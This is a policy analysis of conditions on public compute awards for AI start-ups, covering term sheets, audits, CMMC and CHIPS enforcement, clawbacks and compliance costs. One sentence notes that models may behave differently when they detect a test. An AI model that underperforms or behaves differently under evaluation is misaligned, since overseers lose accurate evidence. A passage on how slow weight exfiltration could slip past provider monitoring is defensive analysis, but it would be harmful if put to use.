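Unlike an ordinary subsidy condition, this proposal reaches companies that are too rich to need public money, and it takes effect before the model exists. But a ministry could not introduce it by redrafting its grant agreements, because the government would need legal control over private chip purchases. That makes the scheme closer to regulation than to a condition on support.

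Belfield's proposals would mostly not cover small developers, because he focuses on training runs of at least 10²⁶ operations. On the figures used earlier, a million GPU hours provide only about a seventieth of that. He acknowledges that the case for his proposals would weaken if better algorithms let developers reach the frontier with fewer chips. A ministry funding a start-up could still use his central idea, because it controls the chips it lends and can refuse access until the start-up accepts the terms.

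### A term sheet for one compute award

Suppose a ministry awards a start-up with thirty employees a million GPU hours, worth £2 each, on a cloud provider's machines. The start-up plans to train a model and sell access without publishing the weights. Its duties are those of the early stage in the previous section's table, including security at SL2. The numbers in this term sheet are illustrative.

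| Term | What the two sides agree |
|---|---|
| Eligibility test | The start-up names its owners, its starting model and the person who approves releases. It submits a safety framework and a dated security plan, and promises not to punish whistleblowers. |
| Tranche 1: 100,000 hours | Available at signing, for small experiments only. |
| Tranche 2: 600,000 hours | Available when an outside reviewer confirms that the SL2 measures listed in the contract are working and a testing body has accepted the test plan. |
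| Tranche 3: 300,000 hours | Available when the testing body has reported on an unfinished version of the model. If that version gets halfway through the practice cyberattack, the start-up needs SL3 and a safety case first. |
| Notice before acting | 15 working days before the main training run, a move of the weights, a change of ownership or a release. The start-up waits for the ministry's answer. |
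| Notice after an incident | A short report within 72 hours and a full account within 30 days. |
| Cure period | 14 days for a late document and 30 days for a security weakness. There is none for releasing the model without approval, deliberately moving the weights without approval or lying to the ministry. |
| Debt | Each hour used adds £2 to a debt. The ministry cancels half when the start-up passes its review before release and the rest two years later, if there has been no serious breach. |
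| Remedy | After an uncured breach, the start-up loses its unused hours and repays half the debt. After a breach with no cure period, it repays all of the debt with interest and cannot apply again for five years. |

The first tranche is small because the start-up needs some computing time before it can afford a security review, and small experimental models are hardly worth stealing. The most expensive check comes before the main training run, while the start-up has no valuable weights to lose.

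Suppose the start-up has used 500,000 hours when a reviewer finds that two former employees can still open the model files. The provider pauses the training run and locks the weights. The start-up closes the accounts and shows from the access logs that neither person used them. If this takes ten days, the start-up loses only that time. If it has not fixed the problem after 30 days, it loses the other 500,000 hours and owes £500,000, half of its £1 million debt. It has 14 days to dispute the decision, as under the CHIPS rule, but the weights stay locked in the meantime.

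The ministry's position is weakest after the start-up has used its last hour of computing time. The ministry then has no more time to withhold, and the most it can demand is £2 million plus interest, which a start-up with a promising model might gladly pay. The ministry should therefore also sign an agreement requiring the cloud provider to keep the finished weights on its own machines and block any export or public access until the ministry has approved the release. The start-up could still repay the money, but repayment would not give it access to export or release the model.

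## How compliance is checked

The start-up in the term sheet receives its second tranche of computing time after an outside reviewer confirms its security measures. The ministry still has to decide who reviews them and how much the reviewer may examine. It can rely on self-attestation (the start-up's own declaration that it complies), private auditors, government inspectors or continuous monitoring by the company that runs the chips.

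### Four methods compared

| Method | What the checker sees | What can stay hidden | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | A signed statement and any evidence attached to it | Almost anything | The recipient, in staff time |
| Private audit | Documents, staff and systems within an agreed scope | Anything outside the scope, and lapses between visits | Usually the recipient |
| Government inspection | The same, plus the results of surprise visits and test break-ins if the contract allows them | Copies kept elsewhere, and lapses between visits | The state |
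| Monitoring by the compute provider | Chips in use, logins and data leaving the provider's machines | Laptops, offices and other providers' machines | The provider at first, then whoever pays its bill |

The two former employees could still open the start-up's model files. Under self-attestation, the ministry would hear about this only if the start-up had checked its accounts and chose to report the problem. A founder could honestly sign a statement that access was under control and be wrong. A private auditor would find the accounts by comparing the staff list with the access list, as long as the audit covered that server. A government inspector could do the same without giving notice. The cloud provider can see every login, but it doesn't know who has left the company unless the start-up tells it.

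Private auditors have a reason to be lenient if the start-up chooses them, pays them and decides whether to rehire them. The ministry can weaken that incentive by choosing the auditor and paying the fee out of the award. Government inspectors don't depend on the start-up's money, but the state has to train them and keep them on the payroll.

If the two accounts stay open for 30 days, a surprise visit on a random day of the year has about an 8 percent chance of falling within that period. With four such visits, the chance that at least one does is 29 percent. An audit announced weeks ahead may miss the accounts entirely, because the start-up will close them first. A provider with an up-to-date staff list could flag the accounts on the first day.

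The provider can't detect every problem. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and the provider would probably notice if someone copied all of it in an afternoon. A thief who spread the copying over a month would move less than 7 gigabytes a day, which could pass for ordinary traffic. The provider can see that a job on 1,000 chips has started, but it can't easily check whether the start-up first ran the tests it promised. It also earns money from the start-up, so the contract should oblige it to report certain events directly to the ministry.

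Models can behave differently when they detect a test, so a passed evaluation is weaker evidence than a passed inspection of locks and logs.

### The US defence precedent

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, has the longest relevant experience with checking compliance. A contract clause has required its suppliers to follow NIST SP 800-171 since 2017, according to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*. The standard's 110 requirements cover information that is sensitive but not secret, such as engineering drawings. At first, contractors simply declared that they complied.

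In July 2019 the department's inspector general published an audit that found contractors did not consistently apply the required controls to their networks. Some did not require a second factor at login or enforce strong passwords, and some had not dealt with known network weaknesses. RAND expects a second login factor even at SL1.

The department responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. According to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*, the first version was meant to require companies across the defence industry to undergo an outside assessment before they could win certain contracts. The Biden administration reviewed the programme in 2021, cut its five levels to three and let many more contractors assess themselves. Officials then spent most of the next three years writing the regulations.

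| Level | What the contractor holds | Requirements | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or an accredited private assessor, depending on the contract |
| 3 | The most sensitive of that information | More than Level 2 | Government assessors |

Under the acquisition rule in the Federal Register (2025), a company without a current CMMC result in the department's database is not eligible for a contract that requires one. Like a safety condition, CMMC applies only to companies that want government money.

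Phase 1 of the Defense Department's CMMC programme began on 10 November 2025 and required only self-assessments. Private assessment at Level 2 was due to follow on 10 November 2026, government assessment at Level 3 in 2027, and the full programme in 2028, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. But on 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2, mainly because of the cost to small firms, and gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. It put all later milestones "in abeyance until further notice", according to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*, and told officials to remove outside assessment requirements from existing contracts.

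SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department had more than 1,100 responses from industry by 9 September, and that over half of the respondents supported the pause. This is unsurprising, since many of them would have had to pay for the assessments. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said she wanted a programme less focused on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. Phase 2 was still on hold when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November.

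Contractors still have to meet all 110 requirements in the meantime, but the government again relies mostly on self-attestation, though it carries out some assessments itself. It has also made self-attestation stricter. A contractor must now mark each requirement as met or unmet, and BDO explains that the database calculates the score and rejects anything below 88 out of 110, as well as any higher score if one of the more heavily weighted requirements is unmet. A contractor that scores between 88 and 110 has 180 days to close the remaining gaps, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, and must reaffirm its compliance every year.

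A ministry could easily copy this form. It is harder to carelessly sign 110 specific statements than one general promise, and the signed list is useful evidence if a statement turns out to be false. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that two related contractors agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million over allegedly inaccurate assessments and missing controls.

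Some contractors doubt their own scores. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that self-assessed scores have reached a record high. Yet only two thirds of contractors that submitted scores in 2026 were extremely or very confident that the scores were accurate, according to a survey by the consulting firm CyberSheath that Cybersecurity Dive covered. The median contractor thought it was 70 percent ready for an outside review. These doubts don't prove that the scores are wrong, and CyberSheath has an interest in contractors wanting help. But the ministry has little reason to rely on a score that the company itself isn't sure of.

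The Cyber AB's *Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI* makes the strongest case for outside assessment, arguing that the defence industry has already tried self-attestation and that it failed. The Cyber AB accredits the private assessors, so it would lose from a permanent return to self-assessment, but the 2019 audit supports its claim that self-attestation failed. There is less evidence that certification prevents theft, because the Pentagon paused the requirement before it had applied widely.

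Some contractors are pursuing certification even without the requirement. The assessment company Redspin found that 78.2 percent of the organisations it surveyed in summer 2026 either had a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor or were working towards certification, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Only 23.3 percent of the prime contractors said they were relaxing their demands on the smaller firms they hire. An AI start-up's customers might likewise insist on an outside audit after a government stopped requiring one, although a start-up with few large customers would feel less of that pressure.

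Another difficulty was deciding what needed protection. In MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, contractors say inconsistent markings lead companies to secure whole packages of data when only a small part is sensitive. An AI contract could avoid this by listing the files it covers: the final weights, the copies saved during training, and perhaps the training code. The assessor would then know which systems to examine, and the start-up could leave out unrelated systems such as payroll software.

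### RAND's four models

The Pentagon had detailed requirements for years before it had a reliable way to check compliance with them. Mitch and colleagues found a similar problem when they studied seven US security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. A regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement, and it works less well if any of these is weak. They also sketched and rated three regimes for frontier AI security and a fourth option without binding rules.

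| Model | Who checks | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Government inspectors | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Private assessors, with government approval | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Private assessors, with committee approval | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
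| Self-regulation with government help | Mostly the developers themselves | Low | Low | Low |

The first approach would need an act of Congress and a new institute in the Department of Commerce. A developer would register its model, assess itself and submit a security plan. Officials would then review the plan, inspect the site and try to break into the developer's systems.

The second model is a government-led authorisation programme. It would extend FedRAMP, which clears cloud services for federal use, to AI developers. The developer would first place its service in a high, medium or low tier, depending on how sensitive the data were and how much harm a failure could do. It would write a security plan, and a private assessor would examine the company. The government would then decide whether to authorise it. Afterwards the developer would scan its systems regularly for weaknesses, report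 incidents and renew the authorisation periodically.

In the third model, an industry consortium would write the rules and certify developers that met them. Joining would be voluntary, but members would be bound by the terms. After an outside audit, a consortium committee would review the result and add the developer to a public list. It could later suspend or remove the developer. The consortium would know which measures are practical, but it would also have a reason to keep the standard low enough for its members to pass.

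The fourth option leaves security to each company. The government might share intelligence about attackers, help vet staff and offer test break-ins, but a company could decline all of it.

The second model is the closest to a condition on public support. Mitch and colleagues worry that strict terms would deter developers, because a company can give up federal business. A start-up that depends on public chips can't walk away as easily. The ratings are judgements based on case studies and interviews, so a ministry can use them to compare designs but not to predict how many thefts each would prevent.

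### Auditors and evaluators for AI

California has begun to regulate who may audit AI companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will bar anyone who isn't on a state register from offering or conducting a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An audit that checked only whether a company met the terms of a grant would presumably not count.

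A ministry could borrow the independence rules in AB 1405. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not have a financial or other interest that would be expected to impair their objectivity, and may not review their own earlier work. Nor may they assign anyone who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their records for ten years, and each report must describe the audit's limitations as well as its results. A June 2026 version of the bill on CalMatters also lets the public report misconduct by a registered auditor.

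SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier. An auditor that demonstrates expertise in assessing AI risks can become an Independent Verification Organization, which must report its methods and relevant funding sources every year. Neither law requires an AI company to hire one, but a company has an incentive to do so because a court may consider the audit if someone sues over harm caused by the company's model. The audit doesn't settle the case.

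Industry groups think the laws came too early. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance told lawmakers national and international standards were still developing. A hearing summary on Citizen Portal says the California Chamber of Commerce warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits. The objection is partly right, because the Pentagon's assessors could work through a published list of 110 requirements, but an auditor deciding whether an AI company is "safe" has no such list. An itemised contract would partly fill that gap for a ministry's own recipients.

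Illinois will both regulate audits and require them. Its SB 315 requires the developers it covers to be audited every year from 2028, which should give auditors steady work and a reason to hire and train staff.

Annual audits still leave long gaps between checks. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, and so could learn about a dangerous test result or a hurried release decision in time to object. However, an evaluator who works alongside the research team every day may become reluctant to report it. The pledges are also voluntary, so the companies could narrow the evaluators' access later. They do not cover start-ups that made no such promise.

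California may eventually require frontier companies to have verification organisations working inside them. On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state officials to consult national experts and advise him by 16 November on whether this would be feasible and effective. A ministry could require access for an evaluator in its next award without waiting for that advice.

### How many assessors exist

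The Pentagon had around 100 accredited assessment firms in May 2026, but experts cited in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said it needed thousands. According to the security vendor PreVeil, those firms had issued about 1,600 Level 2 certificates by June, or roughly 16 each. The CMMC programme was then six years old, and the standard its assessors were checking had applied since 2017.

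Nobody can count AI auditors in the same way yet, because California's register won't open until 2027. The number will also depend on what a ministry means by qualified. Inspecting server rooms and access logs takes different skills from testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, and an auditor may have only one set. Government bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI can do some of the model testing without charging the developer. For security checks, a US agency could use the Pentagon's assessors, who already know NIST SP 800-171, which is on RAND's SL3 list. Some of them may be free because of the pause.

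A ministry also needs far fewer people than the Pentagon, which was trying to certify much of an industry. Suppose it funds 50 start-ups, and one review takes three people two weeks. Annual reviews would take 300 person-weeks, or about seven full-time assessors. Quarterly reviews would take 27 assessors. Placing a full-time evaluator inside each company would take 50 people, all with skills that the leading laboratories also want to hire.

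With seven assessors, the ministry could review each start-up just before its main training run and rely on the provider's logs for the rest of the year. Self-attestation would be enough for duties that are easy to verify later, such as publishing a safety framework. For the few start-ups near the frontier, the ministry could pay for surprise visits or an embedded evaluator.

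## What happens when recipients break the terms

Suppose a developer has received $50 million of public support and could save $12 million by skipping a required safeguard, such as a separate, guarded network for its model weights. The ministry has a 40 percent chance of detecting the breach. If it does, it can demand the whole award back, but the developer has already spent much of the money, so the ministry can recover only half. The developer's expected loss is therefore 0.4 × $25 million, or $10 million, which is $2 million less than it saves by skipping the safeguard.

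Now suppose that the ministry pays half of the award and withholds the rest until it has verified compliance. If it catches the developer in breach, the developer loses the $25 million it was still due and half of the $25 million it has received. The expected loss is 0.4 × $37.5 million, or $15 million, so the safeguard is now the cheaper choice. If the ministry withholds W of an award A, detects breaches with probability q and can recover a share r of the money it has paid, the expected loss is

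q × [W + r × (A − W)]

With these figures, withholding $10 million is enough to bring the expected loss up to $12 million, where breach stops paying.

The formula assumes that the ministry acts on every breach it finds. Suppose instead that it refuses to release withheld money after a breach, but tries to recover money already paid only half the time. If the ministry paid everything at the start, the recipient's expected loss falls from $10 million to $5 million. If it withheld half, the expected loss falls from $15 million to $12.5 million, which is still just enough to deter the breach. Withholding is therefore useful when a ministry is hesitant to reclaim money, as governments have often been.

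### The CHIPS record so far

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its report *Semiconductors* (2026) found that US chip subsidies covered 49 projects at 24 companies by July 2026, up from 40 at 19 a year earlier. Most milestones have an anticipated date, which the company can miss without penalty, and a later due date, after which it can no longer collect the milestone's payment. If the company has not finished the whole project by its clawback date, the government may demand back what it has already paid.

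By April 2026, 11 companies had completed 24 milestones, all by their due dates and about half by their anticipated dates. Another nine milestones were behind their anticipated schedule, but no unfinished milestone was due yet. The penalties for lateness have therefore hardly been tested. These figures exclude Intel, whose deal the government rewrote, and seven recently funded projects.

The Department of Commerce amended the awards of 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026. Many of the changes concerned workforce activities such as training, and some removed a childcare requirement. One company moved anticipated dates, due dates and clawback dates for two projects, which will now finish two years later than planned. It told GAO the delay made room for another project it could open sooner. The change may have benefited the public, but a clawback date puts little pressure on a company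 that expects to be able to move it.

There is no public sign that the government has used either of the guardrail clawbacks, which cover expansion in countries such as China and sensitive research with certain foreign entities. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) had identified no award that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced. GAO describes no recovery from a company in the incentives programme either. These reviews might not include a confidential settlement. The companies may have complied, or the government may not have found their breaches. It is also early, since Commerce announced the first final award only in September 2024.

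Commerce has also taken money back because it concluded that the government had set up a recipient unlawfully. It had awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a non-profit organisation, to run a national chip research centre, and cancelled the award in August 2025 after consulting the Department of Justice. Commerce reclaimed most of what it had paid, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for costs such as leases. In a separate research programme, Commerce stopped paying one recipient for completed milestones while it reconsidered its priorities, and the recipient stopped work in February 2026.

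Cancellations like these weaken the threat of withholding money, so a ministry that relies on that threat also has to pay compliant recipients reliably. Suppose the developer with the $50 million award thinks it has only a 60 percent chance of receiving the withheld half even if it complies. Its expected loss from a breach drops from $15 million to $11 million, and skipping the safeguard becomes profitable again.

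### Intel's amended award

In November 2024, Intel agreed to build or modernise chip factories in return for up to $7.865 billion, which the government would pay as Intel met milestones. In August 2025, the Trump administration converted this award and money from a military chip programme into a 9.9 percent stake in Intel. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, includes the amended contract.

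| Term of the 2024 award | After the amendment |
|---|---|
| Project milestones | Removed |
| Sharing cash flow above set thresholds with the government | Removed |
| Reporting requirements | Removed |
| Workforce policies | Removed, except where the law requires them |
| Limits on expanding chip production in certain countries | Kept |
| Limits on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Kept |
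| Ban on using the award for dividends or share buybacks | Kept |
| Possible repayment if a project is not complete by its clawback date | Kept, but "complete" now means that Intel has spent the money |

Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, and it received the remaining $5.695 billion at once. Commerce treated all six projects as complete when it amended the award, according to GAO, so the penalty for late completion no longer has any practical effect. Intel also kept its duty to carry out the worker and community commitments that the CHIPS Act requires. But that duty is enforceable under the contract only until the projects are complete, so on a literal reading it lapsed almost immediately.

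The two guardrails and their penalties stayed in force. Congress had written them into the CHIPS Act, whereas Commerce had negotiated Intel's milestones itself and could negotiate them away. An AI ministry could do the same with a requirement for SL2 security that appeared only in the contract. Parliament could set a minimum security level in the law that funds the programme and leave the ministry to negotiate anything stricter.

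### When the state owns shares

Shares can partly serve the purpose of a contract term. If Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51 percent, the government may buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share. Intel's chief financial officer said the conversion into equity was meant to deter the company from selling that business.

A government that owns shares in a company can lose money by punishing it. The US government's stake in Intel was worth $8.9 billion when it made the deal and about $44.6 billion on 15 July 2026. Recovering the whole CHIPS award would bring in $7.865 billion plus interest. If news of a breach pushed Intel's share price down by 18 percent, the government would lose more on its shares than the award was worth. Commerce officials would therefore have a financial reason to overlook a breach by Intel, though nobody has shown that they have done so.

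Shareholders have some reason to want a company to be safe, because a serious accident could destroy the value of their shares. But this only gives them a reason to prevent harm that the company would suffer. If thieves copied a start-up's model and used it to attack hospitals, most of the victims would own no shares, and the start-up might lose more from admitting the theft than from the theft itself.

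Commerce has since taken equity from several other recipients, including the mining and magnet company USA Rare Earth. The British fund's stakes are much smaller, but it too would want its start-ups to close their next round of private investment, which a public finding of poor security could ruin. A ministry can reduce this conflict of interest by letting a body that holds no shares, such as UK AISI, decide whether a start-up has broken a safety term. The CHIPS office similarly had an independent risk team for its investment decisions. Its former chief risk officer argues in Factory Settings' *How CHIPS Adopted Risk Practices from Banking* that every future government investment programme should have one.

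### What regional subsidies show

American states have attached clawbacks to job subsidies for decades, so their record provides more evidence than the young CHIPS programme. *Money Back Guarantees for Taxpayers*, a 2012 survey by the subsidy-tracking group Good Jobs First, found penalties in 178 of 238 state programmes, but exceptions or official discretion weakened the penalties in 84 of those. Only 21 programmes published enforcement totals, and only 14 named the companies they had penalised and gave the amounts.

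Duke University's *When Do Firms Deliver on the Jobs They Promise* (2022) found that about 63 percent of the subsidies in its sample met their job targets. The paper considers this an upper bound because it could study only subsidies with disclosed results. Companies that had donated to state campaigns and received their subsidy in a re-election year were 14 to 16 percentage points less likely to meet the target. Companies with more labour violations in the state also did worse. By analogy, an applicant's past security failures might help a ministry judge whether the applicant will keep to the terms.

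The same researchers found that companies that met their targets were more likely to win later subsidies. Losing future awards is therefore a penalty that requires no court action, but it may not deter a start-up that needs only one award before it can raise private money.

Governments often lower the target instead of punishing the company. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that Texas cut one company's job-creation target a day before the deadline. In New York, a 2016 state audit found that staff regularly adjusted job targets afterwards to match what companies had delivered, so on paper the companies had complied.

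Wisconsin's deal with Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, is the best-known renegotiation. In 2017 the state offered nearly $3 billion in tax credits for a $10 billion display factory with up to 13,000 jobs. Foxconn built something much smaller instead of the promised factory and hired too few people, so the state refused to pay the credits. In 2021 the two sides agreed on up to $80 million for 1,454 jobs and $672 million of investment. The state protected most of its money because it had tied the credits to results, but local governments were less protected because they had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land and infrastructure.

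Local governments can recover all their incentives when the breach is obvious and the company has the money to repay them. Dell opened a computer factory in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, in 2005 and closed it in 2010. It repaid the incentives the city and county had given it, which totaled more than $20 million. The closure was indisputable, and Dell was large and profitable. A start-up that broke a security condition by leaving two old accounts open on its server could contest the facts and might not have the cash to repay.

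US courts may enforce even harsh terms. According to the law firm Kutak Rock, a Michigan appeals court in 2014 upheld a 100 percent clawback against the glassmaker Owens-Brockway, which had called the clause an unfair penalty.

The California Competes Tax Credit lets a company claim each year's credit only after it has met that year's targets for hiring, pay and investment. The state's tax agency audits companies and can recover credits they have already claimed. Hyman, Freedman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Firm Responses to Hiring and Investment Subsidies* that the state recaptured 37 percent of the credits it had offered, but nothing from most companies.

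Hyman and colleagues used the scoring system to measure the programme's effect on jobs. The state ranks applicants by the credit they request relative to the wages and investment they promise. Companies can't aim precisely for the cutoff because it depends on who else applies. In the preferred estimate, applicants that met the cutoff later employed about 30 percent more people in California than those that narrowly missed it. Other estimates were as low as 11 percent. The researchers found little sign that the companies had moved these jobs from other states. But California also chooses companies carefully, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of audits and clawbacks.

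The political scientist Nathan Jensen (2017), in *The effect of economic development incentives and clawback provisions on job creation*, found that the main programmes in Maryland and Virginia had essentially no effect on job creation. He fixed his methods before seeing the data and compared subsidised companies with similar ones that received nothing. Leaving out the companies subject to clawbacks did not improve the result. Even the companies that kept their promises had apparently created few jobs beyond those that would have existed anyway.

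Officials' access to information seems to matter more than publicity. *Tax Giveaways Create More Jobs When Someone's Watching*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a study in which states with internal disclosure laws needed fewer subsidies to create the same number of jobs. One of the researchers says a subsidy with internal monitoring brings as much benefit as two without it. Laws requiring disclosure to the public had little effect, partly because governments posted outdated information or switched to incentives the laws didn't cover. An AI ministry should therefore make sure it receives the security logs and test results, even if it can publish very little of them.

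### An outside enforcer in Europe

In the European Union, the order to repay public money usually comes from a different body than the one that paid it. Member states need the European Commission's approval for most subsidies that could distort competition. If a state grants aid without approval and the Commission finds that the aid breaks the rules, it orders the state to recover the money with interest. These cases differ from breached conditions because the state should not have given the aid in the first place, but they are still a useful test of whether an outsider can force a reluctant government to collect.

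In the largest case, the European Commission decided in 2016 that Ireland had given Apple up to €13 billion in unlawful tax advantages. Ireland appealed to defend the tax arrangements that attract foreign companies. Apple paid about €14.3 billion, including interest, into an escrow account in 2018, and the EU's highest court ruled for the Commission in September 2024. Ireland then received the whole sum because it had been held in escrow during the litigation.

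Without such an account, recovery can take even longer. In 1999 the Commission ordered Italy to recover unlawful reductions in social security contributions from companies in Venice and Chioggia. Italy still had not finished in 2015, when the court fined it €30 million plus €12 million for every further six months of delay. An outside enforcer can overcome a government's reluctance to recover the money, but it still needs that government's officials to collect it.

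An AI programme could copy the escrow account by requiring a recipient to deposit the disputed sum before it appeals against a finding of breach. A small start-up may not have the cash, so the ministry would need to set aside part of the award at the start.

### False declarations under US law

In the United States, the False Claims Act provides another way to enforce terms that an agency has neglected. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge. An employee or other insider can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered.

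The $13 million settlement of November 2026 followed several smaller ones over cybersecurity. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 out of 110 for its compliance with NIST SP 800-171. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its actual score was −142. The scale goes below zero because a contractor can lose several points for one missing control. MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after it received a federal subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

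Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle claims by a former cybersecurity director that it had misrepresented its compliance. The director, who had sued in 2015, received $2.61 million of the settlement. A seven-year wait would put off many employees, and a start-up could be out of business by then. But an insider may already know about a weakness that an annual inspection would miss, so the prospect of a reward can make detection much more likely than inspections alone would.

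The Act punishes false statements rather than poor security. A contractor that honestly reports a score of −142 may lose business, but it has not made a false claim. This gives companies a reason to admit their weaknesses, but also a reason to prefer vague declarations that nobody can prove false. The Pentagon's itemised form leaves less room for vagueness. A government without such a law could write a whistleblower's reward into its award agreement, but it would probably need legislation to threaten triple damages.

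### Why ministries hold back

A ministry that has nearly finished funding a model will be reluctant to stop the project. Suppose a start-up has used 900,000 of its million GPU hours when an inspector finds that it skipped a required test. Ending the award would save only the remaining 100,000 hours, but it would look like wasting the 900,000 that the ministry can't recover either way. Officials may understand this and still dread explaining an abandoned project to parliament.

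The contract can end computing time automatically when the reviewer reports a serious breach, and require any official who wants to restore it to sign and publish the reasons. Penalties also need to be small enough for officials to use. The CHIPS Technology Clawback obliges officials to demand the entire award even for a minor violation, which they may hesitate to do. An AI contract could instead take away 5 percent of the remaining computing hours for a late incident report and require full repayment only for deliberate breaches.

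Ministers also become attached to companies they have praised in public. The quiet changes in Texas and New York suggest that officials find it easier to lower a target than to announce that a company missed it. An independent body could rule on breaches, but that would help little if the ministry could rewrite the terms first. The ministry should therefore have to publish any amendment that weakens a safety term, leaving out a few technical details, and get the testing body's consent before the amendment takes effect.

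Some recipients can't repay. Former baseball player Curt Schilling promised Rhode Island 450 jobs at his video game company in 2010. The company went bankrupt two years later, and the state had to seek repayment alongside other creditors, as The American Prospect recounts. The solar panel maker Solyndra cost the US government about $527 million when it defaulted on a loan in 2011. According to the former CHIPS risk officer, the scandal made the government too cautious about financing risky projects.

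A ministry can ask for a bank guarantee or a first claim on the company's assets, but an AI start-up's most valuable asset may be its model weights. In a bankruptcy, creditors would want to sell the weights to the highest bidder, who might have worse security than the start-up. The agreement that keeps the weights on the cloud provider's machines should therefore also require any buyer to meet the same security terms. The ministry would need advice on whether this requirement would be enforceable under local insolvency law. Withholding part of the award is simpler, because money the ministry has not yet paid can't be lost in a bankruptcy.

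### Revoking computing time

A cloud provider can cut off a start-up's access to chips within minutes of the ministry's instruction. Recovering cash takes far longer, and the delay weakens the deterrent. Suppose the developer from the beginning of this section received all $50 million upfront and would have to repay $25 million five years after a breach. If it expects to earn 15 percent a year on its money, that repayment is equivalent to about $12 million today. Its expected loss therefore falls from $10 million to $5 million, less than half of what it saves by skipping the safeguard.

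Cutting off computing time also avoids the problem of recovering money that a start-up has already spent, because it can't use next month's GPU hours in advance. The threat of a cutoff is strongest during the main training run. After that, the ministry has to rely on its agreement with the cloud provider to hold the finished weights.

A penalty this fast can do real damage if the ministry is wrong. Holding 1,000 chips idle for ten days wastes 240,000 GPU hours, worth £480,000 at £2 each. The provider should therefore save the training run before pausing it, so that the start-up can resume from the same point, and lend the idle chips to someone else in the meantime. If the reviewer finds no breach, the ministry should restore the lost hours and extend the start-up's deadlines by ten days.

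## Whether the conditions keep small developers out

If a secure network for model weights costs $20 million, it takes 20 percent of a $100 million budget and 0.2 percent of a $10 billion one. Real costs rise somewhat with a company's size, but some are fixed. A start-up with one valuable model and a company with fifty both need a locked server room, an outside review and a few experienced security engineers. The larger company has probably hired those engineers already and can spread their salaries over millions of customers.

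A safety condition can defeat the purpose of the support, because high fixed costs are hardest on new entrants. A founder who spends two months with auditors also loses two months of work on the model, while competitors keep improving theirs. In the worst case, the only applicants that can afford to meet the conditions hardly need public money, and the programme increases the concentration it was supposed to reduce.

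This objection applies more fully to a law than to a condition, because a condition comes with money. A start-up that receives $30 million and spends $20 million of it on safeguards is still $10 million better off. But safeguards also take time. If they delay the model by six months and each month costs the company $2 million in lost sales and idle staff, the delay costs $12 million. The start-up would then be $2 million worse off, so it would decline. It gains from the award only if

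support − cost of safeguards − cost of delay > 0

With these figures, the start-up gains if the delay is shorter than five months. A ministry that reviews plans quickly can therefore keep a start-up in the programme without paying more or dropping a safeguard. The calculation should include only safeguards the start-up would not have bought anyway.

### What the safeguards cost

Basic capability tests are fairly cheap. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, reports that one project spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks. That is about $4,400 per model, or about $36,000 if the testers run everything eight times to check consistency. The article's writers promote a shared format for reusing test results, which gives them a reason to stress the cost of repetition.

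Dangerous-capability evaluations can cost much more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder hacking test that uses serious, unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran the test. Canal sells evaluations, so he benefits if customers expect to pay for good ones. A public testing body could spread the cost by using the same flaws in tests for several start-ups.

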